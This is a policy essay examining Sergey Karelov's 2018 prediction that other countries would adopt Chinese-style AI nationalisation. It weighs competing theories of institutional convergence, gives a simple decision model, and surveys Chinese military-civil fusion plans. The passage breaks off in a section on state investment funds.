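# Chinese-style AI nationalisation and whether other countries are converging on it

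## The 2018 claim that countries would follow China, and the terms needed to test it

In autumn 2018 the technology entrepreneur Sergey Karelov argued that other countries would adopt China's way of organising artificial intelligence (AI). His article, *AI Nationalism and AI Nationalization Are ahead*, was published by the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a Moscow non-profit that publishes on foreign policy. China had combined its civilian and military technology efforts and, by Karelov's account, had almost caught up with the United States within a few years, so he concluded that other countries had "no other option but to go down the same path". He used the phrase "Chinese-style AI nationalization" to mean that the state and private business pool their AI resources for national and military advantage, whether or not the state owns the companies.

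Eurasia Daily Monitor's *‘Special Outsider’* (2019) names Karelov, the founder of Witology, as the author and dates the article to the previous autumn. The council also included it in a December 2018 working paper, *International and Social Impacts of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Scheftelowitsch, Karliuk and colleagues, 2018). Japan, Canada, Singapore and China had issued national AI strategies in 2017, and by Karelov's count the number of countries announcing one more than tripled in 2018. In the United States, the Department of Defense set up a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and the White House put AI first among its technology priorities for research budgets.

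### Hogarth's essay and its ladder of state measures

Half of Karelov's vocabulary came from *AI Nationalism*, an essay that the investor Ian Hogarth published in June 2018. Hogarth predicted that rapid progress in machine learning would bring about "a new kind of geopolitics", and he saw three sources of instability. Commercial uses would create vast businesses and destroy millions of jobs, and in the extreme case the country that invested most effectively would end up with the strongest economy. New weapons and cyber operations might give military supremacy to whoever invested earliest and most aggressively. General-purpose AI might also speed up science, which Hogarth suspected would unsettle the world most of all. His example was a state whose AI let it build the first viable fusion reactor. He predicted that governments would act to avoid being on the losing side.

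Hogarth then listed nine things a government can do, roughly in order of how commonly governments had done them over the previous decade:

1. Fund machine-learning research in universities and institutes.
2. Shape standards and regulation to suit domestic concerns and companies.
3. Subsidise venture capital.
4. Invest directly in key companies.
5. Become a key customer of the country's own leading companies.
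6. Block foreign takeovers of domestic AI companies.
7. Block foreign investment in them.
8. Block their partnerships with foreign companies.
9. Nationalise them.

Hogarth expected much more activity at the bottom of the list, and some of it had already begun. In January 2018 France announced that foreign takeovers of AI companies would need government approval, and in March President Trump blocked a takeover of the American chipmaker Qualcomm. Hogarth himself was worried about Britain, where Google had bought the London laboratory DeepMind for £400 million in 2014. He asked whether the government should have stopped the sale, and whether it might still buy the laboratory out and make it independent.

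Only the ninth measure puts a whole company in the state's hands, and none of the nine obliges a company to work for the armed forces. Google had just decided to let a Pentagon contract lapse, and Hogarth cited this as an example of a private company's interests diverging from a state's. But none of the nine measures covers how a state might respond to such a refusal.

Hogarth thought China was far ahead in national AI strategy and credited protectionism with building its technology companies, but he did not offer it as a model. He called nationalism "a dangerous path" and hoped that AI would become a global public good under an international non-profit. Until then, he accepted a defensive "AI patriotism" for smaller countries. The phrase caught on, and in April 2019 a writer in the New Statesman (2019) wrote that the prediction did not look exaggerated.

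### What Karelov added

Karelov kept Hogarth's term, AI nationalism, and added a second, AI nationalisation. In the RIAC article, AI nationalism means that a country puts its own economic and military interests first instead of cooperating openly with other countries. AI nationalisation replaces the usual separation of state and business. The government and the country's own companies pool their resources, match their pace of innovation, and direct their strategic aims towards economic, geopolitical and military advantage for the state.

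Karelov traced AI nationalism partly to high expectations. Soldiers and politicians hoped that AI would make almost every industry more efficient, transform weapons and command, and perhaps tip the nuclear balance, though Karelov conceded that this was "largely hypothetical". The other source was "technological entanglement", meaning that companies from rival countries had tied together their work on technology with both civilian and military uses. Alphabet, Google's parent, ran AI research in China, while Chinese investors held stakes in Silicon Valley companies. Karelov wrote that China, the United States, India, Britain and France had all announced some form of AI nationalism, along with military AI programmes, by the end of August 2018.

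Later writers have used "AI nationalism" more narrowly. *The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects* (2024) limits the term to policies that hamper the production or trade of foreign AI, whether or not they are intended to, and distinguishes it from AI sovereignty, under which a nation develops AI within its own borders. Aaronson's examples in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* include export controls on advanced chips, local-content rules, and computing incentives that exclude foreign firms. By this definition, a government that funds its own laboratories generously is not necessarily nationalist.

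The claim that other countries would follow China because it succeeded depends on four conditions. China must have caught up, and its fusion of civilian and military technology must be the reason. The benefit of leading in AI must be so large that no government will accept second place. Finally, it must be true that no other arrangement can work as well, but Karelov gave no argument for this.

The Russian edition of the working paper (Karelov, Karliuk and colleagues, 2018, *Международные и социальные последствия использования технологий искусственного интеллекта*) includes an index of how China and the United States compare in AI. The index uses a method from the University of Oxford to average scores for hardware, data, research and commercial activity, and gives China 17 and the United States 33. Karelov preferred the judgement of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which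 advises Congress and which, drawing on a hearing in March 2017, rated the two countries about equal. Karelov's reasons all concerned China's military intentions. China gave AI and autonomous systems top priority in weapons development, planned to leapfrog whole stages, and wanted AI for *shashoujian* or "trump card" weapons, which strike a stronger enemy at its weakest point.

The evidence that fusion caused the catching-up is weaker. Neither assessment measured fusion, and Hogarth instead attributed the strength of Chinese technology companies to decades of protection at home. If Hogarth was right, AI nationalism was the policy worth copying. The effect of fusion was still unclear seven years later. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) examined 2,857 AI-related contract notices from the Chinese military. They found many newer suppliers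 among the winners but could not tell whether the fusion strategy had brought them in.

### Leaders, outsiders and a shared destination

Karelov counted only the United States and China as leaders, and in the RIAC article he described their strategies as "radically opposed". In his account, China would continue the practices alleged in a June 2018 White House report: protecting its market, stealing intellectual property, forcing foreign companies to hand over technology, harvesting expertise from universities, and backing Chinese investors in foreign technology. The United States would try to stop these practices, and he did not describe it as adopting them.

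Karelov classed all other countries, including France, Germany, India and South Korea, as outsiders. He expected them to become "AI colonies" that supply the leaders with data as earlier colonies supplied gold and silver. He said little about how they might escape this, noting only that Europeans hoped to combine their scattered strengths. He called Russia a "special outsider" that might still compete because of its Soviet scientific legacy and its habit of responding asymmetrically to stronger rivals. Karelov did not address a difficulty that Hogarth had noticed. Industrial policy differs between countries that host the largest AI companies and countries that only buy from them, and a government with no large AI company has little to integrate.

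Karelov nonetheless held that both groups would take the same steps, though he specified only one, building "combined national civil military complexes" to develop AI. He expected the companies to resist. On 1 June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon system that classifies drone images, after about 4,000 of its 85,000 employees had signed a petition. Within days Gregory Allen of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote that Google's engineers had an ethical duty to join selected national-security projects. Sandro Gaycken, whom Karelov identifies as a senior adviser to NATO, said the CIA should force Silicon Valley's "naive hippy developers" to understand. Both men were expressing opinions and had no power to compel anyone. Karelov's chronology is also unreliable. He presents a letter against autonomous weapons,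 signed by 116 AI figures, as part of the industry's defence of Google in August 2018, but a footnote in Karelov and colleagues dates the letter to August 2017, more than nine months before Google's announcement.

Karelov admitted that it was hard to picture the United States having start-ups serve giant corporations, the giants serve the military, and specialists work where soldiers sent them. He thought that whether this could happen depended on fear. The RIAC translation reads, "Any democracy ends where a high level of danger for national security begins." In the Russian version by Karelov and colleagues, democracy ends where someone *declares* a high level of threat. This is a different mechanism, because leaders then need only persuade the public, which Karelov thought feasible after Trump's election.

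The Russian version on RIAC's website has a longer ending. In it, Karelov calls the coming order "authoritarian-democratic AI capitalism" and lists, with heavy irony, what would have to happen for him to be wrong. Globalisation would continue, America's AI giants would refuse to work with the Pentagon, China would give up its plans for dominance, and democratic ideals would help to win the race. The list omits fairly ordinary possibilities. American companies might choose to work for the Pentagon and keep the right to stop. Governments might intervene heavily in AI and still not resemble China. Distinguishing such cases from the one Karelov predicted requires a clearer idea of what other countries would be copying from China.

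### Military-civil fusion and the four questions

Military-civil fusion is China's national strategy for making civilian and military technology, industry and research serve each other. McFaul and colleagues trace it to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged defence enterprises to make civilian goods under a policy of "civil-military integration"; Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it a pillar of defence policy. "Civil-military integration" is also the general term for how far any country's civilian and defence industries share technology, people and production.

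Chinese officials now say "fusion" less often in public. McFaul and colleagues say the reasons are unclear, but *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* attributes the change to the friction the term caused with the United States and argues that Beijing never stopped pursuing the strategy. The University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC, 2025) describes a broader successor called "national strategic integration". Comparing countries by the labels they use would therefore give the wrong result even for China.

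Four questions about a country's AI companies get closer to the arrangement itself.

| Question | What counts as a move towards the state | What does not count by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the company? | The state buys shares or takes the company over | A ban on foreign buyers |
| Who sets its goals? | Officials choose its priorities, or attach them to money and permits | A national strategy that companies may ignore |
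| Does the military have assured access? | A standing right, or a dependable channel, to the technology | One contract that the company may let lapse |
| Can the company refuse? | Laws or penalties that make refusal impractical | A company that agrees willingly |

In an invented country, Norland, the government buys 60 per cent of the only important AI company after a foreign bid for it. The company's charter keeps ministers out of its research decisions, and the defence ministry has no right to its products. When the army asks for a targeting system, the board refuses and suffers no penalty. The company's ownership has changed greatly, but its goals, the state's access to its products and its freedom to refuse have not. This is a nationalisation in the ordinary sense of the word, but almost nothing that Karelov predicted has happened.

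Norland's purchase is an example of hard nationalisation, in which the state takes ownership or direct command of a company. In soft nationalisation, the government gains control step by step through rules, contracts and pressure, while the company stays private. In state steering, the state directs private companies through funds, permits, procurement and party or official channels. A country that used these last two methods could come much closer to China's approach than Norland did, without buying any shares.

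A military can gain access to a company's technology even when the company has the right to refuse to supply it. The Chinese robot maker Unitree said in August 2025 that it had always been a civilian company and that third parties had made every military modification to its machines. War on the Rocks, an American national-security publication, accepts that this is broadly true but sees it as the problem, because the technology reached the armed forces without a direct order, a classified contract or the company's consent. If a military can get what it needs this way, the company's right to refuse does very little to keep its technology out of military use.

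### Convergence, and countries that merely intervene more

Convergence here means that the gap between other countries' arrangements and China's on these four questions shrinks over time. Measuring it requires comparing them with China on at least two dates. Suppose state control over companies' goals is scored from 0 to 5, and between the two dates a country goes from 1 to 2 while China goes from 3 to 4. Both governments have become more interventionist, but the gap is still two points. China's position does shift. In 2023 it set up a Central Science and Technology Commission under the Communist Party, which IGCC likens to a return to the centralised, party-led system of the Cold War. The gap could also shrink because China loosened its control, but that would not mean other countries had followed it.

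Much of what is called AI nationalism has no bearing on the four questions. Three of Hogarth's nine measures block foreign takeovers, investment or partnerships. A government could use all three while the country's companies remained privately owned, set their own goals and refused to work with the army. Export controls on chips restrict whom a company may sell to, but the company can still refuse to sell to its own government.

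Governments may also pursue national AI for very different purposes. E-International Relations' *AI Nationalism and the Multipolar Future* contrasts China with India. China uses AI built on its cultural heritage partly to project its language and culture abroad, while India's programmes digitise manuscripts and ancient sites and build tools for the country's many languages. Both states are spending on national AI, but this does not show whether an Indian company could turn down its defence ministry, or whether that has become harder since 2018.

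Karelov's claim is stronger than convergence in one respect, because it includes China's success as the cause of other countries' changes. A government that tightened control of AI companies after a cyberattack, or by reviving its own wartime law, might become more like China without having followed its example.

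## Theory: why rival states might copy one another, and why they might not

Political scientists, economic historians and sociologists have each tried to explain why institutions in different places become similar. The explanation Karelov had in mind is that states copy a successful rival. But countries can also end up with similar institutions because they face the same shortages, because their officials are unsure what works, or because each government misjudges what the other is doing.

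### Competition between rivals

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz set out the best-known argument that competition leads states to copy one another. States live in anarchy, by which Waltz meant that no authority stands above them to protect them. Each has to protect itself, and how much strength it needs depends on what its rivals can do. When one state finds a better way to organise for war, the others become less safe. They can recover by adopting the innovation, and those that don't risk falling behind or losing a war. Over time the main competitors come to resemble one another, whatever their ideologies. Waltz's example was the Prussian general staff, which other powers imitated after Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71.

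This supports Karelov's argument only if China's arrangement is the most successful one. Waltz expected states to imitate the most capable competitor, and the index in Karelov's working paper gave the United States almost twice China's score, so the obvious model in 2018 was American. China was following the United States in research at the time. Min, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?*, compared the two countries' computer-science papers and found that China's lag in AI research topics disappeared in 2018, although the quality of its papers still trailed. They attribute China's speed to open access to algorithms and papers, its diaspora and returning researchers, and weakly protected data. They do not list military-civil fusion, which Karelov credited. However, research topics are a narrow measure and do not show how either state runs its companies.

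Waltz's theory also leaves states a choice. A threatened state can build up its own strength or find allies, and a country under American protection might buy American AI instead of building its own. The theory doesn't specify which of a rival's features will spread, either. An army could copy China's drones without its government changing company law.

### Late development

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron offered a different reason for countries that are behind to lean on the state. Marx had held that less developed countries would come to resemble industrial ones. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), Gerschenkron called this a half-truth, because being late may itself make a country develop in a fundamentally different way from the leader.

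In the book's argument, as Fishlow (2003) summarises it, people in a backward country can see what others have achieved, and the contrast with stagnation at home creates political tension. That tension pushes the country to invent institutions that substitute for the capital, skills and entrepreneurs it lacks. The further behind it is, the stronger the substitute must be. England industrialised through markets, Germany needed large banks to supply capital, and Russia, further behind still, needed the state. Late industries also tend to be large, to need a lot of capital and to depend on borrowed technology, which fairly describes an AI industry built on imported chips.

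If the argument carries over to AI, latecomers may come to resemble China without copying it. China was itself a latecomer, and a French or Indian government facing a shortage of private capital might turn to public money even if it had never studied Chinese policy. By the same logic, the leading country has no reason to change, whereas Karelov expected leaders and outsiders to take the same steps. The argument also implies that a latecomer should need the state less as it catches up.

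The state is only one possible substitute, as the German banks showed. Min and colleagues draw a similar contrast in Asia, where businesses led South Korea's development with government aid, while the Communist Party and the ministries led China's, with business in a secondary role. Fishlow adds that Gerschenkron paid too little attention to the domestic interests that compete to control an interventionist state, and to the many countries where intervention failed. Because Gerschenkron was explaining industrial growth, his theory bears on who funds companies and sets their goals, but it doesn't explain why a company should lose the right to refuse military work.

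### Imitation under uncertainty

Sociologists have found that organisations copy one another even without the pressure of war or poverty. In *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) described the paradox that once a set of organisations forms an established field, rational people who try to change their own organisations make them more and more similar. This change can be "coercive", when a government or a powerful partner applies pressure, or "normative", when professionals with the same training carry the same ideas from one employer to the next. The kind most relevant to AI is "mimetic" change, a standard response to uncertainty. When managers cannot tell what a technology will do or which goals to pursue, copying a respected organisation spares them from working out an answer and protects them from blame.

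Copying need not make governments more efficient. DiMaggio and Powell cite research on civil-service reform in American cities. The first cities to reform did so for their own reasons, and a city's size, immigrant population and the strength of its reform movement predicted whether it would reform early. Later, these characteristics no longer predicted which cities reformed, because reform had become something every proper city government was expected to adopt. National AI strategies may have spread in the same way. A government can publish a strategy, open an AI office and name a national champion without knowing what AI will do.

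Karelov's claim rests on the stronger assumption that governments copy what has worked. *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation* separates this from copying what is common and from copying organisations with certain traits, such as large size. It tests all three on companies' choice of investment bank in 539 acquisitions between 1988 and 1993. Uncertainty made companies more likely to copy common choices and, to some extent, the choices of particular kinds of company, but no more likely to copy choices that had turned out well. Companies copied those only when the results were very conspicuous. If governments behave similarly, China's success would have to be unmistakable before it led others to imitate it, and in 2018 experts still disagreed about whether China had caught up. However, choosing a bank is far cheaper and easier to reverse than reorganising an industry.

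### Mutual misreading

Two states can also drive each other towards tighter control without either wanting to imitate the other. In a security dilemma, one state's effort to make itself safer leaves another less safe. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, adds the idea of "dual-use distinguishability", meaning how easily a foreign state can tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones. This depends partly on the technology and partly on the country that holds it. Outsiders find the two uses harder to tell apart when private companies are subordinate to the state, and when civilian and military industries are closely integrated.

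The resulting spiral has four steps:

1. One government draws its AI companies closer, perhaps for reasons of growth or safety.
2. Its rival can no longer tell the civilian work from the military work and assumes the worst.
3. The rival restricts trade and secures its own military's access to its own companies.
4. The first government takes this as proof of hostile intent and tightens further.

Kot's evidence comes from American export controls. From the 1990s the United States approved dual-use exports to civilian users in China and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen the Chinese military. As Chinese companies, the state and the army became harder to tell apart, officials decided they could no longer maintain this distinction, and in October 2022 they restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to the whole country. The case supports the first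 two steps and half of the third, since it shows the United States limiting what China could buy but not taking charge of American labs. Kot cautions that a single case cannot establish a general theory, and that the contrast between American markets and Chinese state capitalism may be too neat.

Analysts have commented on the rest of the spiral, but there is little proof of it. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic in early 2026, and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the National Security Agency, as evidence that Washington will not let a company's values override national security. American analysts often regard Chinese labs as effectively nationalised. According to the article, both readings are incomplete, and an American breakthrough could push Beijing towards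 tighter control. But analysts do not make policy, and the article gives no example of Beijing taking over a lab in response to an American move.

*The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) describes a rule from the last days of the Biden administration that sorted countries into three tiers for access to American chips. Eighteen countries had almost free access, most others faced caps, and about 25 adversaries faced an effective ban. Countries that had been content to rely on American technology now had a reason to want their own. Frazier fears a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which each defensive step reduces cooperation and produces the hostile world that everyone was preparing for. In this account, these countries are responding to the fear of being cut off by the United States, and China's example plays no part.

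Better information could slow a spiral caused by rivals misreading each other. Chris Lehane of OpenAI has suggested an international body for AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and potentially including China. But inspection would reassure a rival only if the civilian labs really were civilian, and would confirm its fears if they served the military.

### The cost of adopting an innovation

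A state may want to copy its rival but be unable to. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the American political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that the spread of a military innovation depends on its financial intensity and the organisational capital it requires. Financial intensity is how much the innovation costs and whether the civilian economy already makes the components. Organisational capital is a military's capacity to change its training, careers and doctrine. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of both, so few navies mastered them even though every navy could see what they did. Nuclear weapons are very expensive but require less reorganisation. States that cannot adopt an innovation look for allies or for ways to counter it.

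Frontier AI looks demanding on both counts. Min and colleagues report a 2018 assessment by Horowitz and others that AI power depends on large data sets, skilled engineers, computing power and cooperation between sectors. Horowitz and others also judged that distant followers can buy systems while the leaders innovate, and that military-civil fusion might give China an advantage. Frazier thinks the shortage of talent may be the biggest obstacle for countries that want AI of their own.

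The best reply is that directing AI companies costs much less than building them. A parliament can pass a law giving the defence ministry priority access to domestic AI without buying any chips. Freely downloadable models have also lowered the cost of entry, and Horowitz himself wrote in 2018 that AI would spread quickly among militaries if commercial development kept driving it. Frazier emphasises the obstacles but still expects countries to become less and less willing to tolerate dependence on foreigners. This reply applies only to countries that already have capable AI companies.

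### American distrust of the state

In his 2000 book *In the Shadow of the Garrison State*, the Princeton political scientist Aaron Friedberg asked why the Cold War did not turn the United States into a "garrison state", Harold Lasswell's term for a society run by specialists in violence. Friedberg accepted that the Soviet threat created real pressure for higher taxes, compulsory service and control of industry. But each proposal had to get past Congress, business and voters, many of whom distrusted concentrated power. Congress never adopted universal military training. The government gave up most of its own weapons production and bought from private companies, and it paid universities and contractors to do much of its research. Friedberg thought these limits helped the United States because they kept its effort sustainable and its civilian economy strong.

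This history fits poorly with Karelov's remark that democracy ends where someone declares a high level of threat. American leaders declared such a threat for four decades, from an enemy with thousands of nuclear warheads. The state grew enormously, but it never took general command of industry.

American distrust of a strong state may block hard nationalisation but do much less to stop soft nationalisation. An arms company that depends on Pentagon orders, for example, is private and may legally turn down work, but it can hardly afford to. The Cairo Review expects the leading AI labs to follow this pattern, with private owners, classified projects, security clearances and government priority in a crisis, and judges that it suits the American system better than public ownership. The distrust may also be fading, since the Trump administration has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel. Even if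 Friedberg is right about the United States, his argument does not cover countries where voters are more comfortable with a strong state.

### Cowen's objection: nationalising would lose the race

The economist Tyler Cowen made a more practical objection in *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, a column that The Free Press published on 15 March 2026. According to the summary in TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), Cowen argues that bureaucratic procurement would wreck the companies responsible for AI progress and hand the lead to competitors. He accepts that AI has become a weapon, that the race is real, and that the Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb under government command. But he says private companies built the strongest AI models, even in China, where the state is far more dominant. He adds that top researchers earn tens of millions of dollars, which no civil-service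 pay scale can match, and that governments have a poor record with advanced software.

Cowen would keep the labs private and let the military buy from them. In *The AI arms race* (2026), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he calls for capitalism and faster technology together with "a prudent technocratic approach to military procurement". He also worries that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself". In a later column, *A Dangerous Turn in AI*, he discloses that he sits on the Economic Advisory Board of Anthropic, one of the companies whose independence he defends.

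Others share his doubts. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, compares AI in 2026 with the internet in 1996 and asks what would have happened if the government had invested in Yahoo or MySpace as its champion. The blogger jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, raises the problem of tacit knowledge, the know-how in people's heads, which a government cannot seize along with the computers.

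The best objection to Cowen's argument comes from his own remark about China. If private companies built China's strongest models, private labs can do well under a government that is able to direct them. The Cairo Review also warns that a takeover could drive away researchers and slow a lab down, and says that Beijing knows this. It describes the state leaving companies in private hands while using computing power, procurement and standards to build "a strategic exoskeleton" around the industry. It warns, however, that the exoskeleton could become too heavy. Cowen's case is therefore strong against hard nationalisation but considerably weaker against state steering, which is closer to what China does.

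Another answer is that private labs may not last. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) points out that frontier models cost a great deal to train, lose their value within months and perform similarly, while open-source and Chinese competitors give away models only a few months behind. If the companies fail, it proposes turning them into national labs under democratic control. The government would then not have to give up a thriving private lab to get a public one. Because the purpose would be public benefit, even a full takeover of this kind would not be modelled on China's example.

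Governments may also ignore Cowen's advice, even if it is sound. They sometimes adopt policies that damage them, and a frightened government might nationalise its labs and then fall behind, as he warns.

### An illustration with numbers

A small model shows how these arguments interact. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. A government is deciding whether to take direction of its AI labs, in the sense of choosing their priorities and pooling their work with the state's. Four quantities enter the decision:

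- *g* is the gain from pooling.
- *s* is the cost in slower innovation.
- *r* is the loss the country suffers if only its rival pools.
- *p* is the chance that the rival does pool.

If the government acts, it gets *g* − *s*. If it does nothing, it expects to lose *p* × *r*. It should therefore act when *g* − *s* is greater than −(*p* × *r*), or in a simpler form:

*g* + *p* × *r* > *s*

When *s* is greater than *g*, this means acting once *p* exceeds (*s* − *g*) / *r*. A leader has much to lose by disrupting good labs, so its *s* is high. An outsider has little frontier innovation to slow down, so its *s* is low, but it may also have little to pool.

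| Case | *g* | *r* | *s* | The government acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 2 | 3 | 4 | if *p* exceeds 2/3 |
| Outsider with resources to pool | 2 | 3 | 1 | always |
| Outsider with few resources | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | if *p* exceeds 1/6 |
| Leader that steers its labs at a lower cost | 2 | 3 | 3 | if *p* exceeds 1/3 |
| Leader for which the race matters less | 2 | 1.5 | 4 | never |

The outsider with resources, which is Gerschenkron's latecomer, acts even when it has no rival to fear, because its gain of 2 already exceeds its loss of 1. Cowen in effect claims that *s* is very large. Once *s* reaches 5 in the leader's case, no level of fear justifies acting, because *g* and *r* add up to only 5. The Cairo Review's point about steering implies a smaller *s*. An article in Lawfare argues that American superiority in AI brings benefits "on the margin" and that talk of a race wrongly implies a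 finish line. If so, *r* is small and a leader has little reason to follow its rival.

Misreading a rival matters because it changes *p*. Suppose the table's first row applies to both leaders. If neither acts, each scores 0. If both act, each scores 2 − 4 = −2. If only one acts, that leader scores −2 and the other −3. Each therefore prefers to leave the labs alone if the other does, and to act if the other acts. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both leaders would be better off if neither acted, but if each comes to believe that the other has probably begun, both will act and the belief will come true. An openly announced American state project could have this effect on Beijing.

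The model treats direction as a single yes-or-no choice, although ownership, goals, military access and the right to refuse can each change separately. It assumes that pooling works equally well whether or not the rival also pools, and it leaves out Horowitz's question of whether a government can carry out its decision. The state is a single rational decision-maker with no Congress, courts or voters, so Friedberg's argument is left out too. Companies cannot resist or move abroad, and countries cannot rely on allies. The model also omits Cowen's worry that a government might misuse what it controls. Most importantly, a government that chooses direction in this model need not copy the Chinese form of control, since it could respond to China with purely American contracts.

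### What each theory predicts

The theories disagree about which countries should change most, what should prompt the change, and which of the four questions it should affect.

| Theory | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Waltz: competition | The strongest rivals adopt whatever seems to give the front-runner a military advantage | One rival stays clearly ahead for years and the other keeps a different arrangement |
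| Gerschenkron: late development | State funding and direction are heaviest in countries furthest behind and ease as they catch up | The leading country's government tightens control as much as the latecomers do |
| DiMaggio and Powell: imitation under uncertainty | Countries with very different needs produce similar strategies and offices, with little effect on what companies may refuse | Governments copy only what suits their circumstances and has visibly worked |
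| Kot: mutual misreading | Each government tightens soon after its rival does and gives that as the reason; inspection or dialogue slows the process | Governments tighten for domestic reasons, whatever the rival is doing |
| Horowitz: adoption capacity | Rich states with adaptable militaries gain dependable access to AI; others buy it, rely on allies or announce plans they cannot complete | Poor or rigid states quickly build working systems |
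| Friedberg: distrust of the state | The United States relies on contracts with private companies, and Congress, courts and business resist anything stronger | Washington takes over a lab, or makes refusal impractical, with little opposition |
| Cowen: private advantage | Labs under government command lose researchers and fall behind | A lab under government command keeps pace with private rivals |

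## Official texts: how the Chinese state directs AI companies

China's laws, plans and regulations are good evidence of what its leaders want from AI companies and what officials may demand, but poor evidence of results. A goal that reappears in successive five-year plans may be one the government keeps missing. Chinese governments have, for example, been trying to join civilian and military industry for almost fifty years.

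### From converted arms factories to a national strategy

From 1978, Deng Xiaoping used civil-military integration to move military resources into a civilian economy that Mao's policies had devastated, as the analyst Elsa Kania recounted in a 2019 article for The Strategy Bridge, *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*. Later leaders became more interested in moving resources the other way, from civilian companies to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

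For a long time, China's efforts to bring civilian companies into defence work had little effect. In the 1990s and 2000s these companies struggled to raise the money or build the skills they needed, according to the Center for a New American Security's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021). Military leaders mostly kept buying from the state-owned arms conglomerates they knew, even when a private supplier may have had something better. Corruption seems to have been part of the reason.

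Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015. In January 2017 the Party leadership created a Central Commission for Military-Civil Fusion Development, headed by Xi. Fusion now covered logistics, recruitment and preparation for wartime mobilisation as well as weapons research, and cities and provinces opened "demonstration zones" for it. CNAS regards this attention from the top as a sign of weakness, because it reflected Chinese leaders' fear that earlier reforms had stalled.

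In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Military-civil fusion was one of the plan's six main tasks. Universities, companies and military units were to stay in regular contact, and the armed forces were to use AI in command decisions, war-gaming and equipment. But the State Council also wanted companies to take the lead in choosing technical approaches and setting industry standards, which suggests that it did not intend to take them over.

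China's Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, runs to 2030. DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) points out that it is the first since today's kind of AI became popular and since the United States restricted chip exports to China. Daily Sabah's *China unveils five-year plan to 'dominate' AI, tech race* (2026) reported that Beijing now presents technological dominance as a core goal of national security.

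Chapter 56 of China's 15th Five-Year Plan (*中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年（2026－2030年）规划纲要*) covers civilian and military cooperation. Its title no longer includes "military-civil fusion" and refers instead to an "integrated national strategic system and capabilities". In Euclera's English translation, military and civilian planners are to align their policies, share resources and make their technical standards compatible. All major infrastructure must meet defence requirements, and the armed forces are to get a better channel for adopting frontier civilian technology. The two sides should work closely together but "fulfil their respective functions", which describes cooperation between separate organisations rather than a merger.

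Tang's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* compares the plan with the two earlier ones of the Xi era and finds mostly familiar language on military-civil fusion. The notable addition is the "green channel" for civilian technology, an exceptional measure that suggests the ordinary route has problems. The PLA's own newspaper complained in 2019 that uptake was slow or stalling in some regions, and in 2025 officials were still trying to simplify the certificates that suppliers need.

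Tang still thinks this plan could achieve more than its predecessors, because the government has issued specific regulations alongside it and purged senior officers who might have resisted. But those regulations cover military theory, fuel supplies, Party discipline and litigation, and none appears to require anything of AI companies.

### What China borrowed from the United States

Several of the new institutions are modelled on American ones. In the mid-1990s the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment published a report on how the Pentagon could save money by using commercial technology. Chinese authors were still citing it more than twenty years later, and Kania writes in The Strategy Bridge that it came up unexpectedly in conversations in Beijing.

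The Central Military Commission, the Party body that commands the PLA, has a Science and Technology Commission that observers compare with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's office for high-risk research. The Science and Technology Commission set up a "rapid response small group" in Shenzhen to bring commercial technology into the military, and the group's early projects included target recognition. Some Chinese reports called the group "China's DIUx", after the Pentagon's outreach office in Silicon Valley. The PLA has also held DARPA-style competitions, including one on machine reading for military intelligence.

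According to CNAS, Chinese scholars also use the phrase "military-civil fusion" for the American system, and Chinese leaders and experts think the United States has the highest level of it. In recent work summarised by the podcast-notes site Personal Learnings, Chinese researchers still borrow from the United States. They call their country's management of technology exports "weak" and propose three tests for restricting a technology, explicitly modelled on American export controls.

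Karelov predicted that other countries would have to follow China, but at the time Chinese planners were studying the United States. If the two systems have come to look more alike, that is partly because China moved toward the American one.

China copied the offices and contests that the American military uses to find and gain access to commercial technology, but not American companies' freedom to turn the Pentagon down. Kania also stresses that the American arrangements grew out of decades of partnership between government and business, whereas Beijing tried to create an equivalent quickly and by plan. Footnotes show that Chinese scholars read the American report, but similarities between the two countries' agencies are weaker evidence of borrowing, because both militaries may simply have been responding to the same problem.

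### State money and the ownership of DeepSeek

Central ministries, local governments and state-owned companies run investment funds. A company that wants their money must offer them shares, but it can also seek funding elsewhere. CNAS counted more than 35 funds dedicated to military-civil fusion since 2015, with planned capital of about $68.5 billion. It is unclear how much of this the funds raised or spent, and some of it may have gone back to the state arms conglomerates that fusion was supposed to expose to competition.

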